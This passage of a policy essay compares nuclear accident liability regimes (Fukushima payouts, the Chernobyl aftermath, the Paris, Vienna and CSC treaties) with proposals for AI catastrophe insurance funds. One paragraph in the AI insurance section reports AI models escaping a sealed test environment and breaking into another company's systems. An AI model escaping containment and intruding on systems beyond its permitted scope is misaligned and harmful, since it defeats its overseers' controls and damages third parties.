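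Housing support has also ended. In October 2026 a court upheld Fukushima Prefecture's decision to stop providing free emergency accommodation (Ziegler, *Japanisches Gericht erklärt Ende der kostenlosen Unterkünfte für Evakuierte aus Fukushima*, 2026). About 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, 82 per cent of them outside the prefecture, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026).

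People from the evacuated towns received much more, but money can't easily replace a community. TEPCO can compensate people for a house or a shop more easily than for the loss of neighbours who have scattered across the country, or of a school that will never reopen. Residents of Tsushima, a district of the town of Namie, were still in court in October 2026.

### The lawsuits against TEPCO and the state

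More than 12,000 people have joined dozens of lawsuits over the accident, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). Many sued the government as well as TEPCO, arguing that regulators should have forced the company to prepare for a large tsunami. Strict liability didn't help them against the government, so they had to show that the regulators were at fault and that this had caused the accident.

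In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, and lower courts have followed it. The Osaka District Court did so on 2 September 2026, finding a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if the government had used its powers. Morimatsu, one of the plaintiffs, called the judgment "almost like a suicide by judiciary". The court's reasoning is hard for victims to rebut, because nobody can test whether a different sea wall would have prevented the accident. It also gives regulators a convenient defence, because they can avoid liability by arguing that their orders would have been ineffective.

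The 221 Osaka plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion yen, about 13 million each. The court awarded about 90 million yen to 103 of them, roughly 870,000 yen each, all from TEPCO. The plaintiffs said they would appeal. On 28 October the Tokyo District Court also rejected a claim against the state and ordered TEPCO to pay just over 63 million yen to 212 people, about 300,000 yen each.

In August 2026, 176 other plaintiffs, who had fled to Hokkaido, settled with TEPCO and dropped their claims against the government. TEPCO apologised, but the parties didn't disclose the amount. The plaintiffs' leader said they accepted because they could not "endure any more exhaustion", according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

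### Fukushima and the American limit

The American limit of about $16.3 billion is worth about 2.6 trillion yen. TEPCO has already paid 4.5 times as much.

| | Yen | Dollars | Compared with the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's indemnity contract | 189 billion | $1.2 billion | 7 per cent |
| Paid to residents and businesses by March 2026 | 7.94 trillion | $50 billion | 3.1 times |
| All compensation paid by August 2026 | 11.74 trillion | $74 billion | 4.5 times |
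| TEPCO's estimate of the final total | 13.76 trillion | $86 billion | 5.3 times |

The exchange rate makes the gap look smaller than it was because TEPCO made most of its payments when the yen was stronger. At 110 yen to the dollar, its payments so far would total $107 billion, or 6.5 times the American limit.

The American scheme has an initial advantage because the law already requires other operators to contribute, whereas Japan had to create its industry contributions after the accident. But once the Corporation was running, the Japanese scheme paid faster than the American one would. TEPCO paid more than 8 trillion yen ($50 billion) in the first seven years. American operators would pay about $15 billion over the same period, and Congress would have to provide the rest.

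An American accident might also cost less than Fukushima. The cost depends on land prices, population and the rules on evacuation and cleanup, and Japan chose to decontaminate large areas. A single accident isn't enough to predict the cost of the next, but Fukushima shows that the cost can exceed the American limit several times over.

### Could another country do the same?

Japan had several advantages. TEPCO still had millions of customers who needed electricity, and its revenue was 6.3 trillion yen in the year to March 2026. Other utilities could add the cost of their contributions to their customers' bills. The government could borrow at almost no interest for more than a decade.

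Borrowing cheaply made the compensation much easier to finance. At 5 per cent, interest on the outstanding 7.92 trillion yen would be about 396 billion yen a year, twice what all the nuclear operators pay in general contributions. The debt would keep growing unless TEPCO paid far more or taxpayers contributed. A poorer country borrowing at that rate might have decided it couldn't afford to pay its victims in full, even if its law, like Japan's, set no limit on the operator's liability.

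## Paying victims in other countries

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, wind carried radioactive material across Europe. According to the legal scholar Vanda Lamm, as quoted in a review from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), the Soviet Union "refused to pay compensation to any foreign victims". Taxpayers in other countries covered some of the losses.

After Chernobyl, West German producers withdrew contaminated milk and destroyed vegetables ready for harvest, and shoppers refused fresh food that was safe to eat. The IAEA reported estimated losses of several hundred million marks. Germany had paid about €238 million by 2010 (The Local, *Germany still paying for Chernobyl fallout*, 2010). Britain restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep and had paid its farmers £12.1 million by January 1996 (Hansard, *Chernobyl compensation*, 1996).

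Chernobyl's victims in other countries had almost no legal route to Soviet money. The Soviet Union had joined no nuclear liability treaty, and it had no special law on nuclear compensation even for its own citizens. Another government could have tried to claim compensation under general international law. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* lists some precedents, including a Canadian smelter that polluted Washington state and a Soviet satellite that dropped debris on Canada. But the lawyers consulted for the article thought these cases differed from Chernobyl in crucial ways and that a claim had little chance of success. The Soviet government also denied that the release had harmed other countries.

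Joining the Vienna Convention would probably have let the Soviet Union compensate very few foreign victims, though some people later argued that it would have given them a chance. Only 11 states belonged to the treaty by the end of the 1980s, and it didn't cover damage in Paris Convention states such as Britain and West Germany. The minimum it required from an operator was also only about $50 million at 1986 gold prices.

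The Joint Protocol now closes this gap if both countries have joined it. A victim in a Paris state can then claim against an operator in a Vienna state, and vice versa. Ukraine and Germany have both joined, so after another accident in Ukraine, German farmers could claim from the operator, which would be liable for up to 150 million SDRs (about $200 million). British sheep farmers still couldn't, because Britain has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Russia belongs to the Vienna Convention but not the protocol, so neither group could use the treaties after a Russian accident. This membership information comes from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which last updated its entries for Ukraine in 2011 and Russia in 2014.

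### One court for every victim

Suppose a French reactor contaminates the Black Forest in Germany. Under the Paris Convention, the German victims must claim in France, on the same terms as French victims, and Germany must recognise the French court's judgment.

Using one country's courts makes a liability cap enforceable and spares victims years of argument about which country's law applies. If judges in five countries were awarding damages separately, none of them would know how much of the operator's money was left. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) has similar rules, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) reproduces. Other members can't rehear the case, and they can refuse to recognise a final judgment only for reasons such as fraud, an unfair hearing or a conflict with their public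 policy.

But a German family would have to bring its claim in a French court, where a judge would decide how much to award for cleaning up the forest. German authorities can approve a cleanup, but the operator owes its cost only if the court finds the work appropriate and proportionate. Suttenberg (2016), a lawyer at the American nuclear regulator writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Who Pays?* that the treaties leave each country to set its own standard for what meets that test. A country that tolerates more contamination at home might consider its neighbour's cleanup excessive.

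Equal treatment also has exceptions, because the amount available can depend on which treaties the victim's country has joined. Spain sets its operators' liability at €1.2 billion for damage in countries that belong to both the Paris and Brussels conventions. The amount is €700 million for damage in countries that belong only to the Paris Convention or the Joint Protocol, or that have no nuclear installations. For damage in any other country, the amount depends on what that country would offer Spanish victims.

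A country outside the treaties can set its own liability rules. Austria has joined none of the treaties and sets no limit on liability. An Austrian victim might therefore sue at home, or sue a reactor's supplier, though collecting the money abroad could be difficult. Nuclear exporters want to avoid such claims, which is one reason their governments encourage other countries to join the treaties.

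### The two international funds

Since its 2004 revision took effect, the Brussels Supplementary Convention has provided up to €1.5 billion for each accident. The treaty text, *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party*, sets the total and the operator's minimum share:

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, through insurance or other security | At least €700 million | €700 million |
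| The government of the operator's country | Up to €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| All member governments together | Up to €300 million | €1.5 billion |

If the operator must already cover €1.2 billion, as in Belgium and the Netherlands, its government has nothing to add in the middle layer. The old total was 300 million SDRs, about €357 million at 2006 exchange rates. All 16 Paris states except Greece, Portugal and Turkey belong to the revised convention, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights*.

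The CSC is also open to countries outside Europe. The country where the reactor stands must ensure that at least 300 million SDRs is available. If the damage exceeds the amount that country guarantees, all members contribute to a shared fund. These contributions are collected only after an accident and would currently total 117.9 million SDRs (about $160 million at $1.35 per SDR).

Each member's contribution, in SDRs, is:

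Contribution = 300 × Mᵢ + (uᵢ / U) × 30 × M

Here Mᵢ is the thermal capacity of the country's reactors in megawatts, M is the total for all members, uᵢ is the country's rate of contribution to the United Nations budget, and U is the sum of those rates for all members. Suppose the members have 400,000 megawatts in total. A country with 10,000 megawatts and 5 per cent of the members' UN contributions would owe 3 million SDRs for its reactors and 600,000 for its UN share, or about $4.9 million altogether.

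The treaty also caps each country's contribution at its UN rate plus 8 percentage points, as a share of the total before any caps apply. This percentage can rise as members' nuclear capacity grows. The cap protects countries with many reactors, especially the United States, whose UN rate is 22 per cent. It does not apply to the country responsible for the accident.

A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat adds only about $1.2 million to its country's contribution, but its owner could owe $158 million to the domestic industry layer after an accident in the United States.

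### Who gets the shared money?

Half of the CSC's fund is available for damage in any member country. The other half is reserved for damage in member countries other than the one where the reactor stands. That country can avoid this restriction by guaranteeing at least 600 million SDRs of its own for victims everywhere, without discrimination.

Suppose an accident does 1 billion SDRs of damage at home and 500 million in neighbouring countries, and the home country guarantees the minimum of 300 million. If the court divides each part of the money in proportion to unpaid losses, the home guarantee covers 20 per cent of everyone's losses. The open half of the shared fund then pays 39 million SDRs to domestic victims and 20 million to foreign ones. The reserved half pays foreign victims another 59 million.

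| | Damage, in SDRs | Paid if the neighbours are CSC members | Paid if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 billion | 239 million (24 per cent) | 259 million (26 per cent) |
| Neighbours | 500 million | 179 million (36 per cent) | 100 million (20 per cent) |

The last column assumes that the neighbours can still claim on the home guarantee through the Vienna Convention. They get nothing from the shared fund, which covers only damage in member countries and some damage at sea.

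Romania, for example, belongs to the CSC, but its five neighbours (Bulgaria, Hungary, Moldova, Serbia and Ukraine) do not. After a Romanian accident, much of the reserved half might go unused while people just across the border were short of money.

### Trying to attract more members

In January 2026 the CSC's 12 members agreed to an amendment that would free countries without reactors from contributing. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) says that a global system can work only if such countries join. The amendment takes effect once every member has ratified it.

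Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero calculates in its *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) that the amendment would cost the fund only 3,756 SDRs, or about £4,000. Benin and Montenegro are the only current members that would benefit. The department argues that the amendment removes a possible barrier to joining, but money was probably a minor barrier. Even in the earlier example, a country with no reactors and 5 per cent of the members' UN contributions would owe only about $800,000. Such a country may be more worried about giving up its citizens' right to sue at home.

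Membership may still grow. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that Lithuania and Poland take part, according to BILL's legislative tracker page *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026). Britain now belongs to both international funds. But some countries with nuclear power plants still belong to none of the treaties, including China and, according to the OECD agency's list, Pakistan.

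### How far the money would go

International money would cover very little of the compensation for a Fukushima-sized accident. The CSC's shared fund is about 0.2 per cent of the $74 billion that TEPCO has paid, and the full €1.5 billion under the Brussels rules is about 2 per cent. Suttenberg considers the treaties workable when cross-border damage is below $1 billion, but increasingly unworkable above that.

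If the Black Forest cleanup cost more than the operator and the funds could pay, Germany could seek the rest from the French government. The CSC expressly leaves open such claims between states. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win, though probably after years of complicated litigation. That litigation would bring back the uncertainty the treaties were meant to remove.

A 2007 US law requires companies that supply nuclear equipment and services to pay the American contribution to the CSC's fund. The Congressional Research Service reported in February 2025 that the Department of Energy was still developing the formula for dividing the bill among them. Charging suppliers is defensible, because the treaty protects them from lawsuits when they sell abroad. But companies can't easily insure against the charge or add it to their prices until they know how it will be calculated. Foreign victims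 shouldn't lose out, since the American government owes the contribution whether or not it can recover the money from suppliers.

### What an international AI fund would need

A failure in an AI model could harm people in a country that has no frontier developer and earns little from the technology. Tran proposes a layered approach in which private insurance pays first, national funds pay next, and governments share the largest losses. Tran deliberately does not design an institution. The clauses of the nuclear treaties are useful for testing whether the idea could work.

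Contributions are the easiest part to copy. Suppose governments agree to provide $10 billion after a catastrophe, with 90 per cent divided according to the computing power their frontier developers use and the rest according to UN rates. If every country joined, a country with 70 per cent of the computing power and a UN rate of 22 per cent would owe $6.5 billion. A poor country with no frontier developer and a UN rate of 0.01 per cent would owe $100,000, or nothing under a rule like the 2026 amendment.

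A cap like the one in the CSC would be a problem for an AI fund, because frontier AI is more concentrated than nuclear power. If a developer in another country caused the disaster, the largest contributor would owe at most 30 per cent, or $3 billion. The fund would then shrink to about $6.5 billion unless other countries made up the difference. Without a cap, the largest contributor might not join.

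Computing power is also harder to verify than reactor capacity. CSC members list their reactors, and other members have three months to object to a mistake. An AI developer can rent chips in several countries, use them for many purposes and keep the details secret. Revenue is easier to audit, but a company that gives away a dangerous model may earn nothing from it. A fund could base its charges mainly on revenue and add a fixed fee for every developer above a training threshold, such as the one in the ARCH bill.

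Choosing a court is difficult because an AI accident may have no obvious location. A company might train a model in California and run it in Ireland, and a criminal in a third country might use it to attack a hospital in Kenya. When an accident's location is uncertain, the CSC gives jurisdiction to the courts of the operator's country. For AI, that would mean the developer's home country, where most of the records and assets are likely to be.

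The Kenyan hospital would then have to make its case in California, though local claims offices could help. Tran describes the compensation schemes for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which paid people without proof of fault, even in conflict zones and countries with weak legal systems. An AI fund could settle ordinary claims the same way and leave disputes to the developer's home courts, but it would still need someone to decide whether a particular model had caused the harm.

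The developer's government shouldn't be the only one able to trigger payment. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to report accidents that could affect others, but lets that country judge whether the effects abroad are significant. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's review, the Soviet Union could probably have kept silent about Chernobyl without breaking that rule. A government might be just as slow to admit that its leading AI company had caused a disaster abroad. An AI treaty could let any affected country ask an independent panel to decide.

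### Why the main AI states might refuse

The countries with frontier developers would provide most of the money, and much of it might go abroad. Tran also expects careful countries to object to paying for mismanagement elsewhere. Competition between the United States and China strengthens these objections, because each would have to trust the other's account of its AI industry and might have to help pay for the other's mistakes. If China stayed out, as it has with the nuclear treaties, the fund would receive no money from the Chinese government and would probably have no claim on Chinese developers.

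Supporters can reply that in return, a treaty could give developers one court and predictable liability, instead of lawsuits in dozens of countries under different rules. Nuclear exporters value this protection, and some stayed out of India partly because of its liability law. But AI companies already sell their products around the world without such a treaty, so they have less reason to pay for one. Importing countries could change that by making it easier for victims to sue foreign developers in local courts, or by requiring developers to hold local insurance. Small countries would probably have to do this together, since a developer could leave a single small market.

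A country with frontier developers could also protect foreign victims without waiting for a treaty. Sweden sets no limit on its operators' liability for damage in Denmark, Finland and Norway, or in countries with no nuclear installations. A national AI fund could accept claims from abroad too, but domestic victims could then receive much less. If a disaster did $20 billion of damage at home and $20 billion abroad, a $10 billion fund open to foreign claims would pay domestic victims $5 billion instead of $10 billion, unless developers contributed more.

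## Designing an AI catastrophe fund on the nuclear pattern

Frontier developers can buy very little insurance against a catastrophe. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is less than American Nuclear Insurers sells for a single reactor site, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright lawsuit. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply frontier models.

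### AI insurance in 2026

Businesses that use AI can buy specialist policies, but the limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Most of the risk is covered by ordinary business policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that such policies accounted for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

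Insurers are now removing this cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a standard form available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. Less cover has gone so far than the number of filings suggests. AIG, for example, has permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so.

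An exclusion leaves a company liable but with less money to pay its victims, which brings back the judgment-proof problem.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $1 million in that period and lost $100 million because of a faulty model could normally recover at most $1 million. The cap doesn't apply to people who haven't signed the contract, but a stranger harmed by the model still needs a legal claim and a defendant that can pay.

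In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills. The intrusion didn't touch customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case.

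OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive can set money aside and may buy reinsurance, but otherwise it has only its parent's money.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In the filing, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this isn't a forecast, but it fits what Kalinich said about the market.

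### Are the fears exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that silent coverage already exists and that insurers sell small amounts of explicit AI cover. Cyber insurance also began this way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey add that lawyers should analyse AI liability in separate categories, because a problem with one kind of claim need not make the others uninsurable.

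This seems right for most AI claims. Even Trout and colleagues, who warn that AI is becoming harder to insure, think businesses could buy explicit cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells such cover and would gain if businesses took the warning seriously.

There is much less reason for optimism about catastrophes. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business AI deployments, so one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of policyholders at once. If an insurer had sold $50 million policies to 1,000 businesses that relied on the same model, it could owe $50 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that events above about $50 billion would be almost uninsurable without governments.

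### Who would pay under each proposal?

Trout and colleagues suggest covering a catastrophe in layers, with ordinary insurers paying first and the government last. In between, frontier developers could insure one another through a mutual, investors could buy catastrophe bonds, and the industry could share the unpaid debts of a bankrupt developer. The group includes employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, although not all of its members endorse every proposal.

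A mutual owned by AI developers could inspect its members and pay for shared safety research. But unless outsiders added capital, it could pay out no more than its members had contributed or promised.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would prepare a law specifying what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Each company would keep some of the risk, the industry would contribute after a disaster, and federal money would come last. CSIS argues that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private insurance grows as optimists expect, though as with the nuclear cap, an unused guarantee can still be a subsidy.

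The amounts are uncertain. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches roughly $500 million of private cover for AI and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the paper, by Trout and colleagues, gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the sizes of the American nuclear layers, and calls the proportions in its AI diagram illustrative. CSIS may therefore have presented nuclear figures as AI figures. Both reports also say the government covers the top nuclear layer, though current law does not commit it to do so for large reactors.

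Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the CSIS paper, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has an author affiliated with Fathom. Fathom developed the idea of licensed private auditors for AI, which CSIS recommends. This is a clear conflict of interest on auditing, though less of one on the backstop.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if the developer at fault can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the American guaranty system for insurers, in which surviving insurers help pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is.

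For example, if a developer with $10 billion caused $30 billion of harm, it would pay $10 billion and the other developers would owe the remaining $20 billion. If there were four others, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would owe $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. The scores are meant to reward safety, but the inputs Friedman suggests are computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, which mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same amount, while one that cut its testing and its revenue would owe less. To reward care, the formula would need to include inspection results or past incidents.

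Friedman would normally make the developer at fault pay everything it can before the others contribute, so that it has a strong reason to be careful. An exception might make sense if bankruptcy would stop important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the developer's technology. In that case, the others could lend the developer the money. Japan made a similar choice when it kept TEPCO in business, and the government has yet to recover most of its money.

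The plan does not cap what the other developers owe. If the harm in the example were $500 billion, they would owe $490 billion and might go bankrupt too. The nuclear industry layer avoids this by capping each reactor's contribution, but victims then bear any loss above the total.

Catastrophe bonds, by contrast, still pay out if the developer goes bankrupt, because investors provide the money in advance and a trust holds it. Trout and colleagues warn that such money is expensive and supplies only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Investors would also need costly safety assessments.

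Other proposals draw on different institutions. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* uses the mutual clubs through which shipowners have insured one another since 1855 as its model. Henson's law review article on government-backed insurance follows Price-Anderson more closely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear operators. But a mandate can't make insurers sell more coverage than they're willing to, so one that requires a large amount would have to accept other security, such as a pledge from the industry.

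| Proposal | Who pays | When they pay in | How much | After what event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, developers, investors, then government | Some before and some after | Illustrative proportions only | A catastrophic loss from frontier AI |
| CSIS | The company, then the industry, then government | Industry pays after the event | About $500 million, then low tens of billions, then an unspecified federal sum | A certified model failure above a loss threshold |
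| Friedman | The developer at fault, then its rivals | After the event | The full unpaid loss | Normally when the developer at fault can't pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Before the event | Whatever the bonds raise | An event defined in the bond |

### Five developers promise $20 billion

Suppose five frontier developers together promise to pay $20 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them. Each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the $158 million retrospective premium for a large American reactor. The gap between companies is much smaller, because an owner of twenty reactors would owe about $3.2 billion.

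If the developer at fault goes bankrupt without paying, the fund has only $16 billion. The nuclear industry layer is also less robust than it looks with 95 reactors contributing, because it would lose 21 per cent of its money if a company that owned twenty of them failed. But that company might keep its other nineteen reactors running after an accident and use their income to pay. An AI developer often sells the same few models to all its customers, so it could lose much of its income if it had to withdraw one after a catastrophe.

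The simplest fix is for each developer to promise $5 billion, so that any four can supply the full $20 billion. If two failed, the fund would still have $15 billion.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. A loss that large probably consists mostly of accounting charges, so it is a poor guide to how much cash the company could pay. A $4 billion pledge would equal about a quarter of that half-year's revenue, or 12 per cent of a full year's revenue at the same rate. If Anthropic could pay in seven yearly instalments, roughly as reactor owners can, it would owe about $570 million a year, or less than 2 per cent of annual revenue.

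Those instalments look affordable while customers keep paying, but customers might stop paying after a disaster. Victims would also have to wait, because four surviving developers paying $4 billion each over seven years would supply only $2.3 billion a year.

A bank guarantee could reduce the risk of default. The bank would pay the $4 billion if the developer couldn't. At an assumed fee of 2 per cent, the guarantee would cost the developer $80 million a year. But banks would probably want collateral, and shares in AI companies would be poor collateral for a debt that falls due after an AI disaster.

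The pledge would give developers a strong reason to watch one another. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster that used up the whole fund, each would pay an average of $20 million a year, $16 million of it for disasters caused by the other four. By comparison, if each of 95 reactors had a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of such an accident, the owner of one reactor would pay an average of about $150,000 a year for accidents at the others.

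Like any flat contribution, though, the pledge gives a developer little reward for preventing its own accidents. Adding Friedman's rule would help. In the example, the $10 billion developer that causes $30 billion of harm would first pay its own $10 billion, and the other four would add $16 billion. Victims would receive $26 billion, compared with at most $20 billion if the pledges were also a liability cap.

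### Saving $20 billion over ten years

A levy could collect the money before a disaster. The five developers could build a $20 billion fund in ten years if each paid about $333 million a year and the fund earned 4 per cent interest. Each developer's yearly payment would equal around 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026.

The main problem is that a disaster could come before the levy has filled the fund. The next table compares a levy with the $20 billion pledge, assuming the developer at fault pays nothing after the disaster. In the last column, developers pay the levy and also pledge whatever the fund still lacks.

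| Years of levy payments | Levy only | Pledge only | Levy plus pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $16.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 2 | $3.4 billion | $16.0 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 5 | $9.0 billion | $16.0 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 8 | $15.3 billion | $16.0 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 10 | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion | $20.0 billion |

A levy alone would provide less than the pledge until the ninth payment. It would provide more if the disaster left none of the five developers able to pay. Combining the two would give victims the most money in every year before the levy is complete, and the two would be equal after that.

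Developers can fairly object that the levy takes cash from companies that are still losing money and might otherwise spend some of it on safety work. They could also complain that a new competitor would benefit from a fund that existing developers had spent years filling. Charging a percentage of AI revenue would partly address these objections, since small companies would pay little and new ones would start contributing as soon as they had sales. The fund would also grow with the industry.

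### What would government money add?

Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that causes around $100 billion of direct damage, which Rosanes notes is a scenario and not a forecast. A full $20 billion fund would pay a fifth of that. Trout and colleagues worry more about what would follow. They say the United States could lose several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI.

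They base this fear partly on what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans, and flights and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened. A backstop agreed in advance might keep insurers in the market after an AI disaster. It would also let the government ask for inspections, better security or a fee in return, while developers still want the guarantee.

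The same history helps the case for waiting. Congress created a federal terrorism programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, which shows that it can act after a disaster and need not guess the size of every guarantee years ahead. But Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged moral hazard. They and CSIS both prefer a scheme in which the industry bears losses before taxpayers do.

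A reasonable compromise would be to start the industry fund now and decide on the federal layer once there is better data. If a disaster happened before that decision, victims would at least have $16 billion while Congress debated the rest.

### Can five companies really share the risk?

Ordinary insurance works because many policyholders pay premiums and few have a loss in any one year. Five developers are far too few for that. Dividing the contributions fairly would also be hard, since $4 billion is a small sum for Alphabet but could ruin a start-up.

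Unlike ordinary insurance, the nuclear industry layer collects money after an accident from companies that can pay, so their wealth matters more than their number. Five developers that included two or three of the world's richest companies could supply more than all the American reactor owners together. Shares based on revenue would protect the smaller members but would make the fund depend heavily on one or two large ones. Legislators could also charge the cloud companies that run the models, provided they set a separate share for companies that are both developer and cloud provider.

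### What if one fault spreads everywhere?

According to CSIS, the main weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a reactor accident happens at one known site, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries and countries.

This is a serious problem for the insurers of those businesses, but less of one for a fund that developers pay for. A reactor accident also harms thousands of households, and nuclear law sends all their claims to one operator. If the developer were liable for a faulty model, the fund would treat the thousands of losses as one event. Insurers could then exclude that event from ordinary business policies, as Trout and colleagues suggest, and go back to covering mistakes that affect one customer at a time. Applying the exclusion would require good records to show whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

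The comparison no longer holds if several developers are at fault together. Suppose criminals find an attack that works on the models of three of the five companies. If those three companies went bankrupt, a $20 billion pledge would shrink to $8 billion. Money saved in advance is the best protection against this, which is another reason to combine a levy with a pledge.

### Enforcing the rules without a licence

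American AI developers have no operating licence to lose, but an insurer can still have considerable power over them if customers insist on proof of cover. CSIS gives the example of Iran's oil exports in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance, tankers carrying Iranian oil could not unload it.

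Large businesses, government agencies and data centres could play the same role for AI by refusing to use models from developers outside the fund. They probably wouldn't do so voluntarily, because there are so few frontier developers that even large customers accept contract terms they would refuse from other suppliers. The government could start by buying only from developers in the fund, then require hospitals, banks and power companies to do the same.

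Congress could also create penalties directly. The draft House bill of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and be audited every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, slightly more than the levy in the example. With a similar fine for failing to pay into the fund, a solvent company would gain nothing by withholding payment.

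The auditors might be too lenient. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that developers would choose and pay them, much as companies shopped around for good credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that rating agencies had no comparable public supervision, whereas a government would license AI auditors and could ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This is a fair answer, but auditors would still want the developers to hire them again. The fund could address this by choosing the auditors and paying them from the levy.

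### A risk that changes every few months

Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows about eightfold in a year, so inspections quickly go out of date. Insurers may not be able to inspect the newest models at all. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

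Collecting payments after a disaster avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to predict how likely the disaster is. The nuclear industry layer can charge $158 million per reactor without knowing the odds of a meltdown. An AI fund built this way would need forecasts only to set smaller shares for safer developers and to choose its total size.

The total would need frequent revision. Congress once went 17 years between increases in the nuclear premium, which would be far too long for AI. The law could instead set each pledge at a percentage of revenue, so that it would adjust every year. To help set the developers' shares, Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, including tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. Insurers could then compare developers without seeing the dangerous details.

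### Developers that never join

American law covers every large reactor in the country, but criminals in the United States can use a Chinese AI model, or download a published model and run it on their own computers without paying anyone. The companies behind those models might contribute nothing to an American fund. Its members could then have to choose between paying for harm done with their rivals' models and refusing to compensate the victims.

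China is also building its own insurance arrangements. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and reserves. According to CSIS, the aim is to speed up AI adoption within China, so American victims probably couldn't count on that money.

Many countries pay victims of uninsured drivers from a fund that insured drivers support through their premiums, because a person hit by a car needs treatment whoever was driving. An AI fund could similarly pay victims of models outside the fund, or models nobody could identify, up to a fixed amount. If it reserved $2 billion of its $20 billion for these victims, it could cover 20 per cent of the losses from a $10 billion attack. The fund could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

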